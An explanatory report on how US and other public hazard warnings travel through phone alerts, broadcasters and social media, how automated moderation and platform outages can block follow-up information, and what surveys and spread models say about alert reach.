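# How automated content removal and platform outages can disrupt public hazard warnings

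## How a public warning reaches people, and where a platform can stop it

A public warning tells people in a given place that a hazard threatens them and what they should do. Weather services, fire departments and county emergency offices send warnings ahead of wildfires, floods, storms and tsunamis, usually over several channels at once, including phone alerts, radio, television, sirens, websites and social media. Private companies own the social media platforms and set their rules. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, enforces its rules largely with software that can delete a post or disable an account without human review. The platforms also have occasional outages. Deleted posts, disabled accounts and outages can each cut off a warning or the further details people look for after a first alert.

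### From the fire to the alert

A warning about a wildfire in Los Angeles County starts when a resident phones in the fire, a camera picks up smoke, or a crew already on the hillside sees the fire turn. Commanders at the scene then decide whether to move people. Los Angeles County (2025) described the next steps in a letter to Congress. Responders use a map that divides the county into standard zones to identify those at risk. The commanders radio their request to a dispatcher, who contacts a Watch Center that the emergency office staffs around the clock, and the staff there write and send the alert. In a large emergency, the county also places a representative inside the command post to work directly with the alerting team.

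The commanders mainly issue evacuation orders, which tell people to leave at once, and evacuation warnings, which LAist explains mean that the threat is close but not yet imminent. The county's fire department now issues a warning for neighbouring zones whenever it orders one zone to evacuate, according to *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (Nicchitta, 2026), a progress report on changes since the January 2025 fires. Not every danger justifies alerting every phone in a district, so California's *Statewide Alert & Warning Guidelines* (2024) give officials a checklist that begins with whether life or property is in imminent danger. Answering "no" to any question is a reason to reconsider a phone or broadcast alert.

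The Watch Center's software turns the decision into a message in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a format that many kinds of machines can read. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), published by the non-profit standards body OASIS, defines the fields. Each message includes a unique identifier, the sender and the time it was sent. A status field distinguishes "Actual" messages from "Exercise" and "Test" ones. Three other fields rate the danger: urgency (how soon people must act), severity (how bad it could be) and certainty, where "Likely" means a probability above about 50%. An evacuation order might be marked "Immediate", "Extreme" and "Observed", with "Evacuate" as the recommended response, an expiry time, and a polygon of map coordinates for the area. When the fire shifts, the county sends an "Update" that references the earlier message and replaces it, or a "Cancel" that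 withdraws it.

The message goes to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) operates. IPAWS checks the sender's identity and the message's CAP format, then passes the message to the channels the sender has chosen. Local offices need FEMA's authorization and approved software to use IPAWS, and some have neither. Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) cites a 2020 audit in which local authorities with access covered 70% of the US population. A county without access has to ask a state official to send the alert, which takes time.

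### Phones, broadcasters and everything else

Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) carry the message to phones. Carriers participate voluntarily and transmit it from their towers by cell broadcast, a single radio signal that every compatible phone in range receives. Ordinary text messages go to one number at a time and are delayed when the network is busy. FEMA notes that cell broadcast avoids this congestion. Nobody has to sign up to receive the alerts, which can contain up to 360 characters, or 90 on older networks, and can include a web link.

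The signal travels only one way, so authorities cannot learn who is in the target area or who received the alert, as FEMA explained when the system launched in 2012. That protects privacy, but it leaves a county with no direct way to see a gap while there is still time to fill it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasters and carriers, tells consumers in *Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA)* that a phone gets no alert if it is off, in airplane mode or out of reach of a participating carrier's tower. Owners can also block everything except national alerts. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) cites letters from 2021 in which AT&T reported repeating an alert every 60 seconds, whereas Verizon repeated it once, a minute after the first transmission. On Verizon's schedule, a driver who entered the evacuation zone ten minutes after the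 first transmission would have seen no alert.

Many other countries use the same technique. The Netherlands has NL-Alert, Germany has DE-Alert and the United Kingdom has Emergency Alerts. Japan broadcasts earthquake and tsunami warnings to phones, and Canada's Alert Ready combines phone broadcasts with radio and television.

Radio, television, cable and satellite companies receive US warnings through the Emergency Alert System (EAS) by two routes. On the older route, each station monitors another station for audio tones that encode the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. If the area matches its own audience, the station rebroadcasts the message for stations further along to pick up. The FCC calls this a "daisy chain". On the newer route, each station fetches the CAP message from IPAWS over the internet, and it must use that version when one is available. The older route still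 matters because it works without the internet. For national alerts, FEMA has direct lines to 77 radio stations that have their own generators and together reach more than 90% of the population, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025). Stations must carry national alerts. They can choose whether to carry state and local alerts, including evacuation orders, and most do.

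Other channels supplement these two. NOAA Weather Radio, a federal network of more than 1,000 transmitters, broadcasts warnings continuously to people who own a special receiver. Los Angeles County sends texts, emails and recorded calls to residents who have registered, but many people never register for such systems. Sheriff's deputies also drive through neighbourhoods sounding a two-tone siren.

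Internet companies can join the official chain. IPAWS posts every public alert to a data feed, where it stays for 30 minutes or until it expires, and any service that signs an agreement with FEMA can retrieve it. The issuing authority signs each alert digitally, so the service can check that it is genuine. Taking part is optional, and streaming services have no duty to show EAS alerts.

An agency's own post on Facebook or X usually travels outside this signed chain. A press officer or a small program posts it from the agency's account, and the platform's rules apply to it as they do to any other post. The National Weather Service describes using social media both to spread warnings and to collect reports of hail and damage, which help its forecasters decide whether to warn people further along a storm's path. Forecasters can therefore lose information when an account is silenced, even before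 they have issued a warning.

The last link in a public warning is other people. After getting an alert, residents phone relatives, knock on doors and look for confirmation before they leave, which researchers call milling. Official alerts also direct people to other sources. FEMA's 2012 guidance told people to turn to radio, television or other sources for details that didn't fit in a 90-character alert, and Los Angeles County now puts a link to its emergency map in every Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA). WEAs don't pass through social media platforms, so a platform can't block them. Platforms matter for the information that follows, such as the map, road closures, a neighbour's photograph of the ridge and news that the next zone has to evacuate.

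### Official warnings and relays

Much of that later information comes from people with no authority to issue a warning. Journalists repeat evacuation orders, and residents copy them into neighbourhood groups. Watch Duty, a non-profit app that began in California, relies on staff and volunteers who listen to emergency radio traffic and publish maps and updates on fires. These relays can arrive before the official alert, because a listener may hear a commander's request while the county is still writing the message. They can also be wrong, and the National Weather Service complains of false storm reports and of pictures that are months or years old.

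A platform can recognise an official sender by keeping a list of government accounts or by checking the signature on a CAP alert, but a relayed warning looks like any other user's post. Copying an evacuation order into a post also removes the machine-readable sender, area and expiry time, as well as the link to any later cancellation, so the order can keep circulating after the county has lifted it. Platforms therefore have reason to trust relays less, even though residents may be getting their most detailed local information from them.

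### Five ways a platform can interrupt a warning

Removing a post does the least damage of the five. People who have not yet seen the post no longer can, and shares of it stop displaying it. Meta's *How technology detects violations* reports that the company makes millions of removals every day, most of them automatic and often before anyone has seen the post. Meta normally notifies the author, though its rules allow several removals at once without a notice for each. Followers are not notified, so they cannot tell that a warning was ever posted if they had not already seen it.

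Disabling an account removes its earlier posts and stops it from sending new ones. People manage Facebook Pages through their personal accounts, so the loss of one press officer's account can lock an agency out of a Page that is still visible, if nobody else can manage it. The owner soon discovers the lockout, but the reason may be harder to find out. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, invited public comments on account bans. According to the Board's summary of the replies, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, many users had never received an explanation, and many could not appeal. People with a grievance are the most likely to write in, so the comments show that this happens, but not how often.

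A platform can also block every link to a website, which affects everyone who tries to share it, including volunteers, reporters and the county itself. The person posting usually sees an error or finds the post gone. The website's owner may not have an account on the platform and may learn of the block only from readers. If a platform blocked Los Angeles County's emergency page, the link in the phone alert would still open, but residents could no longer share it on that platform.

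Platforms may cap how much users can post or how much they can read. A posting limit stops the sender partway through an emergency, so followers see an account that appears active but whose latest update is an hour old. The sender does get a message, and Facebook's is quoted in *Facebook or Instagram Account Restricted*, a help page from Ayrshare, which sells posting software: "We limit how often you can post, comment or do other things". If a program does the posting, that message may end up in an error log that nobody reads during a fire. With a reading limit, the warning goes out normally and the sender sees no sign of trouble, but people who have used up their allowance cannot load it.

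When a platform goes down, all its users lose service at once, including official accounts and the accounts that relay their warnings. The agency gets no violation notice, but the outage is easy to spot. An agency that is watching can switch to another channel, unless the cause of the outage, such as a power cut, has disabled the other channels too.

### How automated moderation works

Most removals and account bans come from the same kind of process. First, a machine-learning model scores how likely it is that a post breaks a given rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that a separate system then uses that score to determine whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. These outcomes are separated by thresholds. For example, a platform might delete anything that scores above 0.95 and send anything between 0.7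 and 0.95 to a reviewer.

Where should the line for deletion sit? Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, *M* the harm of leaving up a post that does, and *F* the harm of deleting one that does not. Leaving the post up costs *pM* on average and deleting it costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so deletion is the better choice only when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful deletion is nine times as bad as the other error, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. This calculation is textbook decision theory, not any platform's published method. Wrongly deleting a post about a road closure is a nuisance on an ordinary day but does far more harm during an evacuation. *F* is then far larger, so a threshold chosen for ordinary days is too low.

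Once Meta decides that a post breaks its rules, its software also acts on new posts that are identical or nearly identical, so one mistaken decision about an evacuation map can affect everyone who shares it. The company acknowledges that software has difficulty with small changes in wording, and that an overly aggressive system would remove millions of harmless posts. The meaning of an evacuation message depends on these small changes, such as "order" instead of "warning" or a different zone number.

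When Meta removes a post, it may also give the account a strike. Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025) states that strikes last a year and may also count against a Page or group that the user manages. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike brings a warning, two to six bring temporary limits on features such as posting in groups, and the seventh brings a one-day ban on creating content. Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025) differs, stating that five strikes can lead to 30-day bans or removal of the account. Under either version, a mistaken strike in June can limit what a volunteer can post in September.

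The user can appeal. Meta is moving in phases towards what it calls AI-first enforcement, but it promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Many users who wrote to the Oversight Board believed that no human had looked at their appeals. Even a fair decision may come too late, since an evacuation order is useful for a few hours at most.

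### Why a warning can look like spam

Meta's *Spam* policy forbids posting "at very high frequencies", whether by hand or by program, and allows the company to restrict accounts that post less often if their content is repetitive. The policy also bans misleading links, pages that redirect visitors to a substantially different domain, and sites that imitate a trusted one.

During a fast-moving fire, a volunteer's page may post every few minutes and share each update to a dozen local groups. The wording barely changes because good warnings follow a template, such as the National Weather Service's example, "has issued a Severe Thunderstorm Warning for the following counties until 5:00 PM". Nearly every post carries the same link, perhaps a shortened one that redirects to a mapping company's unfamiliar domain. The language urges people to act immediately, as scams do. None of this conflicts with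 the policy's stated purpose of stopping people from deceiving or overwhelming users to inflate their audience. But software can easily measure frequency, repetition and unfamiliar links, and Facebook did remove posts about wildfires in 2024.

Better models may help with part of this. Meta reports that its newer systems use more context, and that in early tests one of them cut mistakes about sexual solicitation by more than 60%. Its published examples cover scams, impersonation and adult content, but not emergency posts. A posting limit can also work by counting posts without analyzing their text, in which case a better model makes no difference unless the platform lets it lift the limit.

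## Surveys of how people were warned

A deleted post does more harm when more people would have learned of the danger from it. To find out how people are warned, some researchers ask residents after a disaster where they got their information. Others survey people after a scheduled test of the warning system, sometimes within hours, to ask whether they received the message. Disaster surveys cover real danger, but they rely on memories that may be months old and exclude people who died. Memories are fresher after a test, but nobody needs to flee, and recent US national tests took place in the early afternoon with power and phone networks running normally.

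Researchers also ask different questions. Someone may first hear of a flood on television, prefer text messages, trust a neighbour most and leave only when a deputy knocks on the door. Social media's rank depends on the question. It ranked above television when Californians near a long-burning fire named the best channels, but television came first when Japanese earthquake survivors recalled which sources they had used.

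### Where people turned first

In June 2007 a storm in New South Wales, Australia, damaged infrastructure and interrupted essential services. For *Household disaster preparedness and information sources*, Cretikos, Eastwood and colleagues (2008) approached 320 randomly selected households in Newcastle and Lake Macquarie, and 227 took part. By the day before the storm, 48% of participating households knew of a storm warning, mainly from television. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from 40% to 57%.

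The researchers used a rapid cluster survey, in which a small team can cover a district quickly by picking small areas at random and then a few households within each. US health departments use a version called CASPER (Community Assessment for Public Health Emergency Response) to ask households which information sources they mainly used and which they would prefer. The method can include people who would never join an online survey panel. Television's lead is unsurprising for 2007, before most people had smartphones. About half the households did not know of any warning a day ahead, which is the more useful finding.

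Television was also the medium people most often turned to first after the earthquake that struck Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025). The ministry collected 1,092 questionnaires between November 2024 and February 2025, mostly from people already registered with a survey panel. In the worst-hit towns, a smaller share had turned first to television, and the ministry suggests that some people there had no access to it. The region-wide result therefore probably overstates television's usefulness where the damage was greatest. The ministry also held 57 interviews with local governments, hospitals, companies and other organisations, and about half of the interviewees reported damage to their networks.

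The ministry asked where people looked for information, not what alerted them. The shaking had already alerted them, and a phone alert arrives without anyone looking for it, so respondents may not have counted it as a medium they "accessed". They also answered ten to thirteen months later, after so much coverage of the disaster that many could have misremembered the first few minutes.

### What people say they would prefer

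*A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions* reports a survey of residents of Tustin, California, after a hangar there burned for 24 days. At least half of respondents named text messages among the best ways to receive information about the fire's hazards and health effects, and the same was true of email and of social media. A quarter or fewer chose television or phone calls.

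Those answers concern a fire that lasted for weeks. Residents wanted environmental test results, clean-up news and wind patterns, which are still useful hours after publication. Email works for such updates, but few people would choose it to learn that a fire had reached their street. The survey is therefore good evidence that people want social media for updates after a first alert, but only weak evidence about how they want to receive the alert itself.

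People may also like a channel without signing up for it. Text messages were popular in Tustin, but many local text systems reach only residents who register. Inside Climate News' *What Happens When Emergency Alerts Don't Alert Everyone?* cites a report by University of Colorado Boulder scientists in which only four in ten Colorado residents had opted in to local alerts. The report attributed the low rate largely to a lack of awareness, particularly in communities with language barriers. Visitors to tourist towns are unlikely to have registered.

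Oregon has a statewide portal where residents can sign up with their local alert system. It is more popular in rural areas than around Portland, according to a study covered in OPB's *Oregon emergency alert system more popular in rural areas than metro area* (2026), and floods and landslides are also more common in rural Oregon. More than half of the alerts went out as text messages and only 2% as push notifications. Enrolment figures show what people have set up, which matters more in an emergency than the preferences they report to researchers.

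### Whom people trust

During the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles, many residents had several sources to compare. In *From fire to fault*, Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire to study reactions to the phone alerts. The researchers treated the fires as a test case for earthquake aftershocks, which also bring many alerts at first and fewer later. Respondents most trusted Watch Duty, a volunteer-supported fire app whose map updated as the fires moved.

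In the survey, trust in WEA phone alerts was higher among people who had received more of them. The unhappiest respondents had needed to evacuate but had received an alert late or not at all. An alert sent to the whole county by mistake had little effect on trust. But one resident, a clinical researcher, told CBS News that after a couple of rounds of mistakes they could no longer take the city's alerts "at face value". One interview is weaker evidence than a questionnaire, but the survey's conference abstract gives neither a sample size nor percentages, so it is hard to tell how common that view was.

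The comparison also favours Watch Duty, regardless of accuracy, because people chose to install the app and could delete it if they disliked it, whereas phone alerts reached almost everyone in range. Watch Duty's *Tested by fire, trusted by millions* (2025) reports that more than 8 million people relied on the service in a single week. That is close to the population of Los Angeles County, but the app covered 21 states at the time, and its users included journalists and emergency crews. Its high score shows that people will trust a relay without official authority, but because Watch Duty runs its own app, the score is not evidence of trust in Facebook or X.

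In the Noto survey, 51.9% of respondents said they had seen uncertain information about the earthquake on social media, compared with 42.7% in a nationwide survey in March 2024. The share was about 90% among temporary visitors to the affected area. Of these visitors, 32.6% said uncertain information had caused them damage or inconvenience, compared with about 5% of residents. X was the most common place to see uncertain information in both surveys.

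These figures measure exposure to doubtful posts, which people may well ignore. People who search hardest for news will also see more rumours. Local respondents had at least seven months longer than the nationwide sample to come across a doubtful post, which could account for some of the difference. The gap between visitors and residents is harder to explain by timing, since both groups answered the same questionnaire. Visitors may know fewer neighbours who can confirm or correct what they read.

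For *Wireless emergency alerts*, Bean and Grevstad (2023) surveyed 1,056 people across the United States in the days after a 2021 national test of phone alerts. Many did not understand what the alerts were for, especially the "National Alert" category, but many trusted the system to work properly. More people expected trustworthy information from the label "National Alert" than from the older label, "Presidential Alert".

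### Who received the test messages

On 4 October 2023, FEMA sent a test message to phones across the United States and to radio and television stations. According to *Alerting the Nation* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, FEMA sponsored a RAND study to find out how many people had received the phone message. Phones send no signal back when they receive a cell broadcast, so FEMA could only find out by asking people.

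RAND knew about the test of Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) well in advance, so its researchers could tell people to expect a questionnaire and urge them to answer quickly. They collected more than 80,000 responses within hours. About 91% of adults with working phones said they had received the alert, according to The Alerting Authority's *Do Wireless Emergency Alerts Really Reach the Public?*, a podcast episode with two of the researchers, Andrew Parker and Rachel Steratore. A third of adults said they had never heard of WEA.

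The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade group, got a higher figure for the same test. CTA (2023) surveyed 800 adults online between 4 and 6 October and asked how, if at all, they had received or heard the alert. Respondents could choose several answers, and 95% chose a phone. RAND's figure covers only people with working phones, which should have made it higher than CTA's. CTA's wording may account for some of the difference, since a person who only heard a colleague's phone could truthfully choose that answer. An online sample may also contain more people who keep a phone close by. The gap is only slightly wider than CTA's stated margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

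In CTA's survey, 95% of adults received the test by phone, but only 15% received it by television and 6% by radio, so at most 5% can have depended on broadcasters alone. The Partnership for Inclusive Disaster Strategies, a US disability organisation, found a similar pattern among 421 people who answered a survey it had circulated, of whom 92.8% received the alert by phone and 13.1% by television or radio (*Access Survey Report*, 2023).

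Few people received the broadcast message, even though television had come first in Noto, because the test came in the middle of a working day and could reach only those who already had a television or radio on. In an emergency, people switch one on to find out what is happening. A test gives them no reason to do so, and therefore understates how much they use television once they know something is wrong. A test would understate their use of social media for the same reason, since people also go there to look for news. The national test used only phones and broadcasters, so it does not directly measure how many people would have seen a warning on Facebook or X.

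Tests of local alerts are closer to a wildfire warning because the authority has to target a small area. In September 2022 the FCC worked with 37 emergency agencies on 38 such tests. The agencies trained volunteers, placed them inside the target areas and asked them to complete a survey whether or not the alert arrived. According to the FCC's *September 2022 WEA Performance Exercise* (2023), 91.1% of 518 volunteers received the alert, compared with 89.8% of volunteers in the 2021 national test. Half of those who reported a time received the alert within two minutes. The volunteers knew a test was coming and had agreed to watch for it, so they were probably more likely than the public to notice the alert.

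The FCC found that alerts also reached people well beyond the target areas, which covered between 0.5 and 1.5 square miles. Among 4,768 people who reported receiving an alert outside the permitted area, half were more than 3.13 miles beyond it. Newer phones can compare their location with the target area and suppress alerts meant for somewhere else, but in a small trial with 56 volunteers, only about a third did so. Over time, irrelevant alerts give people a reason to turn alerts off.

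Multnomah County, which includes Portland, Oregon, tested phone alerts across the whole county on 14 August 2025. *Initial Findings from Multnomah County's Test of the Wireless Emergency Alert System* (Higgins, 2025) reports that nearly 8,000 people who had received the alert filled in a survey, and that 91% of them were inside the county. This figure looks similar to the results from RAND and the FCC but measures something different. The county estimated that the test could reach a million people, but it could not calculate what share of them got the message because the carriers did not supply their data.

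Higgins took the 91% as a sign that little of the signal had spilled into neighbouring counties. This is consistent with the FCC's findings, because a three-mile spill is very large relative to a target of half a square mile but modest relative to a county of more than 800,000 people. A county can therefore get an encouraging result from a county-wide test and still alert many of the wrong people when it targets a single canyon.

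The latest national test took place on 17 November 2026, again at 2:20 p.m. Eastern time. It covered radio, television, cable and satellite services but not phones (FEMA, 2026), so the 2023 test remains the most recent national evidence on phone alerts. Langan's *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups* (2026) found no reports of serious trouble among radio stations. Participants must file detailed results by 4 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FCC System Records Nov. 17 EAS Test as Conducted* (2026). Those filings will record which stations received the message and passed it on, but not how many people saw or heard it.

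All of these results describe days when the network was working normally. During the Los Angeles fires, Husker and colleagues found that some local WEA equipment stored alerts during a power outage and sent them long afterwards, when the power returned. A survey after an afternoon test would miss that failure, as well as the effect of sleep. When the Guadalupe River rose in Texas on 4 July 2025, many people slept through the alerts, according to Texas Public Radio's *When every phone alert sounds the same, Texans may miss the one* (2025). Kilander (2025), in *What is 'alert fatigue' and how is it causing a big problem*, adds that the alerts missed some campers and residents who had no signal, had silenced their notifications or did not have their phones with them. These reporters' accounts describe how people missed the warning, but they don't measure how many did.

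### Who misses a phone alert

RAND's sample was large enough to compare the people who received the 2023 test with those who did not. In The Alerting Authority's *Do Alerts Really Work?*, Parker said that the more rural the area, the fewer people reported the alert. He suspects that weaker mobile networks are the cause. The FCC found no significant difference between urban and non-urban areas in its local tests, but with only 518 volunteers spread over dozens of sites, it could easily have missed a modest one. Multnomah, the county most likely to have explored the question, heard from few people in its remote areas. RAND's finding is therefore the stronger evidence.

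Adults over 65 had the lowest reception rate of any age group and were the least likely to have heard of WEA. Parker thinks some may have received the message without recognising what it was. That possibility affects every figure in these surveys, because researchers can record only what people remember and understand. They could not distinguish an older person who dismissed an unfamiliar message as spam from one who never received it.

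Reported reception also varied by carrier and phone brand. Verizon customers reported receiving the alert less often than customers of other major carriers, possibly because Verizon repeated alerts less often than AT&T, at least in 2021. The survey cannot confirm that explanation, and the FCC found no significant difference between carriers in its local tests. Owners of less common phone brands also reported receiving the alert less often. Those brands may include cheaper models with fewer alerting features. RAND's researchers identified 2–3% of respondents' phones as supporting only the first version of WEA and about another 10% as supporting the second, but could not classify some of the rest.

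#### Disability and language

People with disabilities reported receiving the alert slightly less often than others, but most of that difference disappeared when RAND accounted for other characteristics. Parker called the result comforting. In the Partnership's survey, where 44% of respondents identified as disabled, some people received the alert but lost the message when they silenced the alarm. Others could not enlarge the text or could not use the alert with VoiceOver, software that reads the screen aloud. One respondent noticed the alert only after picking up the phone, because it had not appeared on their smartwatch.

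In that survey, 83.3% of phone recipients reported no barriers. But only 9% of the respondents with disabilities were blind or had low vision, and 5% had a cognitive disability. The Partnership considers these groups under-represented, and they are the people most likely to struggle with a short block of text that disappears when someone touches the screen.

RAND did not find large differences for people who do not speak English either. That result covers whether the alert arrived, which a loud tone can signal in any language, but not whether people understood the text. The FCC noted in 2023 that WEA could present messages only in English and Spanish. Multnomah County translated its survey of recipients into ten languages but did not have time to translate the one for people who had missed the alert, so residents who spoke little English and never received the message were among the least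 likely to appear in the county's findings.

#### People who turn alerts off

RAND also asked people whether they had turned off any type of alert. The FCC quotes RAND's finding that 17.5% of adults with phones had opted out of at least one type. The rates ranged from under 5% in six states to 29.5% in Texas. Douvinet, Cain and Jaffrezic (2026), in *Désactiver les alertes d'urgence sans fil*, a French review of why people turn off phone alerts, knew of no other study that had measured opt-out rates.

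Texas also issues many Amber Alerts, which ask the public to look out for abducted children. It issued 54 in 2024, more than a quarter of the national total, while California, in second place, issued 16. CBS News' *The Amber Alert has a problem* reports that Texas usually sent them statewide, so people in El Paso received alerts about children missing hundreds of miles away. Amber Alerts were the type people most often turned off. Texans also turned off warnings of imminent threats and severe weather at higher rates, and Parker found that states with more Amber Alerts generally had higher opt-out rates. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that people who tire of one kind of alert stop paying attention to other kinds.

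Phone design may also affect how many people opt out of alerts. Parker pointed out that Apple's alert screen had a button leading straight to the opt-out settings, and he linked it to higher opt-out rates. Younger adults opted out more often than older ones. People with subsidised phones opted out almost three times as often as others, even though they were slightly more likely to have received the test. Steratore concluded that the subsidised phones were probably working well and that something about the experience of receiving alerts was putting people off, but RAND has not established what it was.

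The number of alerts is one likely reason. US authorities used WEA more than 96,000 times between 2012 and 2025, according to Douvinet and colleagues. They also describe research by Sutton and Wood, based on interviews with 122 emergency managers and an online survey of 2,204 people. Sutton and Wood traced people's weariness to the strain of staying alert, the fear that alerts provoke, the physical effects of that fear and the effort of repeatedly deciding what to do. Technical faults can have the same result. During Storm Goretti in France in January 2026, some people kept receiving notifications long after the original broadcast, sometimes with a siren sound at night, and residents shared tips for blocking them.

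Opting out did not lower reception in the 2023 national test, because phone owners can block evacuation orders but not national alerts. If everyone who opted out had turned off evacuation alerts, and they were as likely as anyone else to have received the test, an evacuation alert would reach about 75% of adults with working phones (0.91 × 0.825), even with the network intact. The real figure should be higher, since many people turned off only Amber Alerts, but the test's 91% is still too high an estimate for a local evacuation order.

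Some people may have turned alerts off without realising it. In Multnomah County's survey of people who missed the test, many did not know how their phones were set, and 20% did not know about WEA or were unsure. About 70% had been in or near Portland, where coverage is good, so Higgins concluded that phone settings were the main cause. That is plausible, but most of the county's residents live in Portland, so they would make up most of the respondents whatever the cause. The respondents who did not know their settings also could not confirm that the settings were to blame.

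### From receiving an alert to acting on it

Surveys offer the least evidence on which source makes people leave. RAND could not study this because the test required no action. Knowing where people turned first doesn't answer the question either. A resident might see an evacuation order on a phone, check it on Watch Duty and leave after a call from a relative. That person could reasonably name any of the three if asked later which was decisive.

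Tricia Wachtendorf, who directs the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, told the Associated Press that people have to hear a warning, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them and confirm it before they react (Fortune, 2025). She added that sending a message at 3 a.m. "doesn't mean someone is hearing it". Parker gives a similar account, but adds that people must have some way to respond, and that their experience of one alert affects how they treat the next.

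Social media probably contributes most by helping people confirm a warning. Removing a neighbour's photograph of a fire could therefore delay people who have already received an official alert. No survey covered here measures how often that happens. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they checked after the first alert, what they found and how long checking delayed them.

The wording of an alert affects how much checking people need to do. Jeannette Sutton, a warning researcher at the University at Albany, told Congress in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (2025) that an effective message has to give its source, the hazard, the location, the time and what to do. Douvinet and colleagues report that only 8.5% of 6,080 WEA messages sent between 2012 and 2022 included all five. People who receive an incomplete message have to find the missing details elsewhere, and may well look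 on social media.

Experiments can measure people's reactions more directly than surveys can. Sutton described one at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which people in a laboratory received an alert about a shooting while researchers measured their heart rate and skin conductance. She suspects that the alert arrived as something like a text message, without the WEA alarm. Such measurements can show that an alert frightens people, but not whether they would leave if they faced a real choice in a real place.

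Parker would prefer to recruit a panel of people before any disaster, agree to pay them for their time and contact them as soon as something happens. Researchers would have the questions ready and could ask about each source while people still remembered the order of events, which would reduce recall error. Survivors would also not get an unexpected call from a stranger. The panel would still lose the people who died, and researchers would at first get the fewest responses from places where the power and phones were out.

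## Models of how warnings spread and what a second channel adds

Surveys and tests show how many people each channel reached on a particular day. To judge the harm when a platform removes a warning, we also need to know how many of those people would hear about the danger another way, and how soon. Researchers estimate this with models, which range from a one-line formula to simulations of whole towns.

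### Combined reach and shared failures

Suppose one channel reaches a share *p*₁ of the public and another reaches *p*₂. If the two are independent, a person misses both with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), so

combined reach = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

with another bracket for each extra channel. Sorensen and Mileti (2018), in *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation*, use the same formula for several warning systems running at once.

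In the CTA survey of the 2023 national test, 95% of adults received the message by phone, 15% by television and 6% by radio. The formula gives a combined reach of 96%, so broadcasters add only about one percentage point while phones are working. If phones fail, television and radio together reach only 1 − (0.85 × 0.94), or about 20% of adults, but those adults would otherwise have heard nothing.

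The formula assumes that people who miss one channel are no more or less likely to miss the other. This makes little difference when audiences are small. If every radio listener in the survey also had the television on, the two would reach 15% together, and if nobody had both on, they would reach 21%. But two channels that each reach 60% of people could together reach anywhere from 60% to 100%, and the formula gives 84%. At night the true figure is probably towards the low end, because a person who is asleep with a silenced phone misses the alert, the television and Facebook.

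Shared faults are a bigger problem. If phones and broadcasters each fail in 10% of emergencies, and the failures are independent, both are down in only 1% of emergencies. But if a power cut disables both in 8% of emergencies, and separate faults account for the rest of each channel's 10%, both are down in just over 8%, compared with 10% for one channel alone. A third channel that needs the same power supply would barely change the result. A battery radio or a deputy with a siren may reach fewer people on an ordinary day, but would be more useful here because it still works during a power cut.

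These failure rates are invented, but shared faults do happen. In the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, power and phone service both failed. *Modeling of multi-hazard warning dissemination time distributions* (Siam, Lindell and Wang, 2024) reports that the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, damaged almost 500 mobile phone towers. Only 12% of residents there received a warning through official channels, but the first waves arrived within about 20 minutes, which left little time for a warning even with the towers intact.

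Most people read social media on the same phones that receive official alerts, over networks that need the same electricity. A Facebook post is therefore a poor backup when the network is down, though it is a good one when a county forgets to send an alert or targets the wrong area. Phone alerts are the better backup of the two, because a moderation error or an outage at Meta does not stop a cell broadcast.

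### How a warning spreads over time

The reach formula leaves out time, and people in the path of a fire have little of it. Rogers and Sorensen (1988), in *Diffusion of emergency warning*, modelled the spread of a warning as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off near the maximum number of people the system can reach. They adjusted that maximum for where people were likely to be at each time of day.

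Sorensen and a colleague, Dennis Mileti, later set out a version with two processes. A broadcast warns many people at once, and those people then warn others. If *w* is the share of people already warned, the additional share warned in a short time step is

Δ*w* = (1 − *w*)(*B* + *Cw* − *BCw*).

*B* is the chance that official channels reach an unwarned person in that step, and *C* measures how readily people pass the message on. The last term avoids counting someone twice if they hear from both sources. Word of mouth is slow at first because few people have the warning, and at the end because few are left to tell. It is fastest when about half the population knows. This produces the S shape, although a strong broadcast can warn so many people immediately that the slow start disappears.

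Rogers and Sorensen used their model to compare warning systems around hazardous facilities. When there was very little time to warn people, or they were very close to the site, sirens worked best combined with either radios that sound an alarm or a system that automatically phones every household. When there was as much as an hour, one technology was enough. So a second channel is most valuable in a fast emergency, when a platform also has the least time to correct a mistake.

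#### Checks against past events

Records of real emergencies support the idea that warnings spread by two processes, but the balance between them varies. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *HEC-LifeSim Life Loss Estimation Technical Reference Manual* (2020) lists where people got their first warning in about thirty events. Informal sources, such as relatives and neighbours, supplied 78% of first warnings in one flood and 5% in another.

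One of those events shows how differently sirens can perform in a test and in an emergency. Nanticoke, Pennsylvania, was covered by sirens for a nearby nuclear plant, and 76.5% of people polled after a late-morning test in 1986 had heard them. When a chemical fire forced an evacuation at about 2 a.m. the following March, only 34% first learned of it from the sirens, and 38% heard from other people. The two siren percentages measure slightly different things, because someone woken by a neighbour might also have heard the sirens later. Even so, a planner who relied on the test would have expected the sirens to alert more people.

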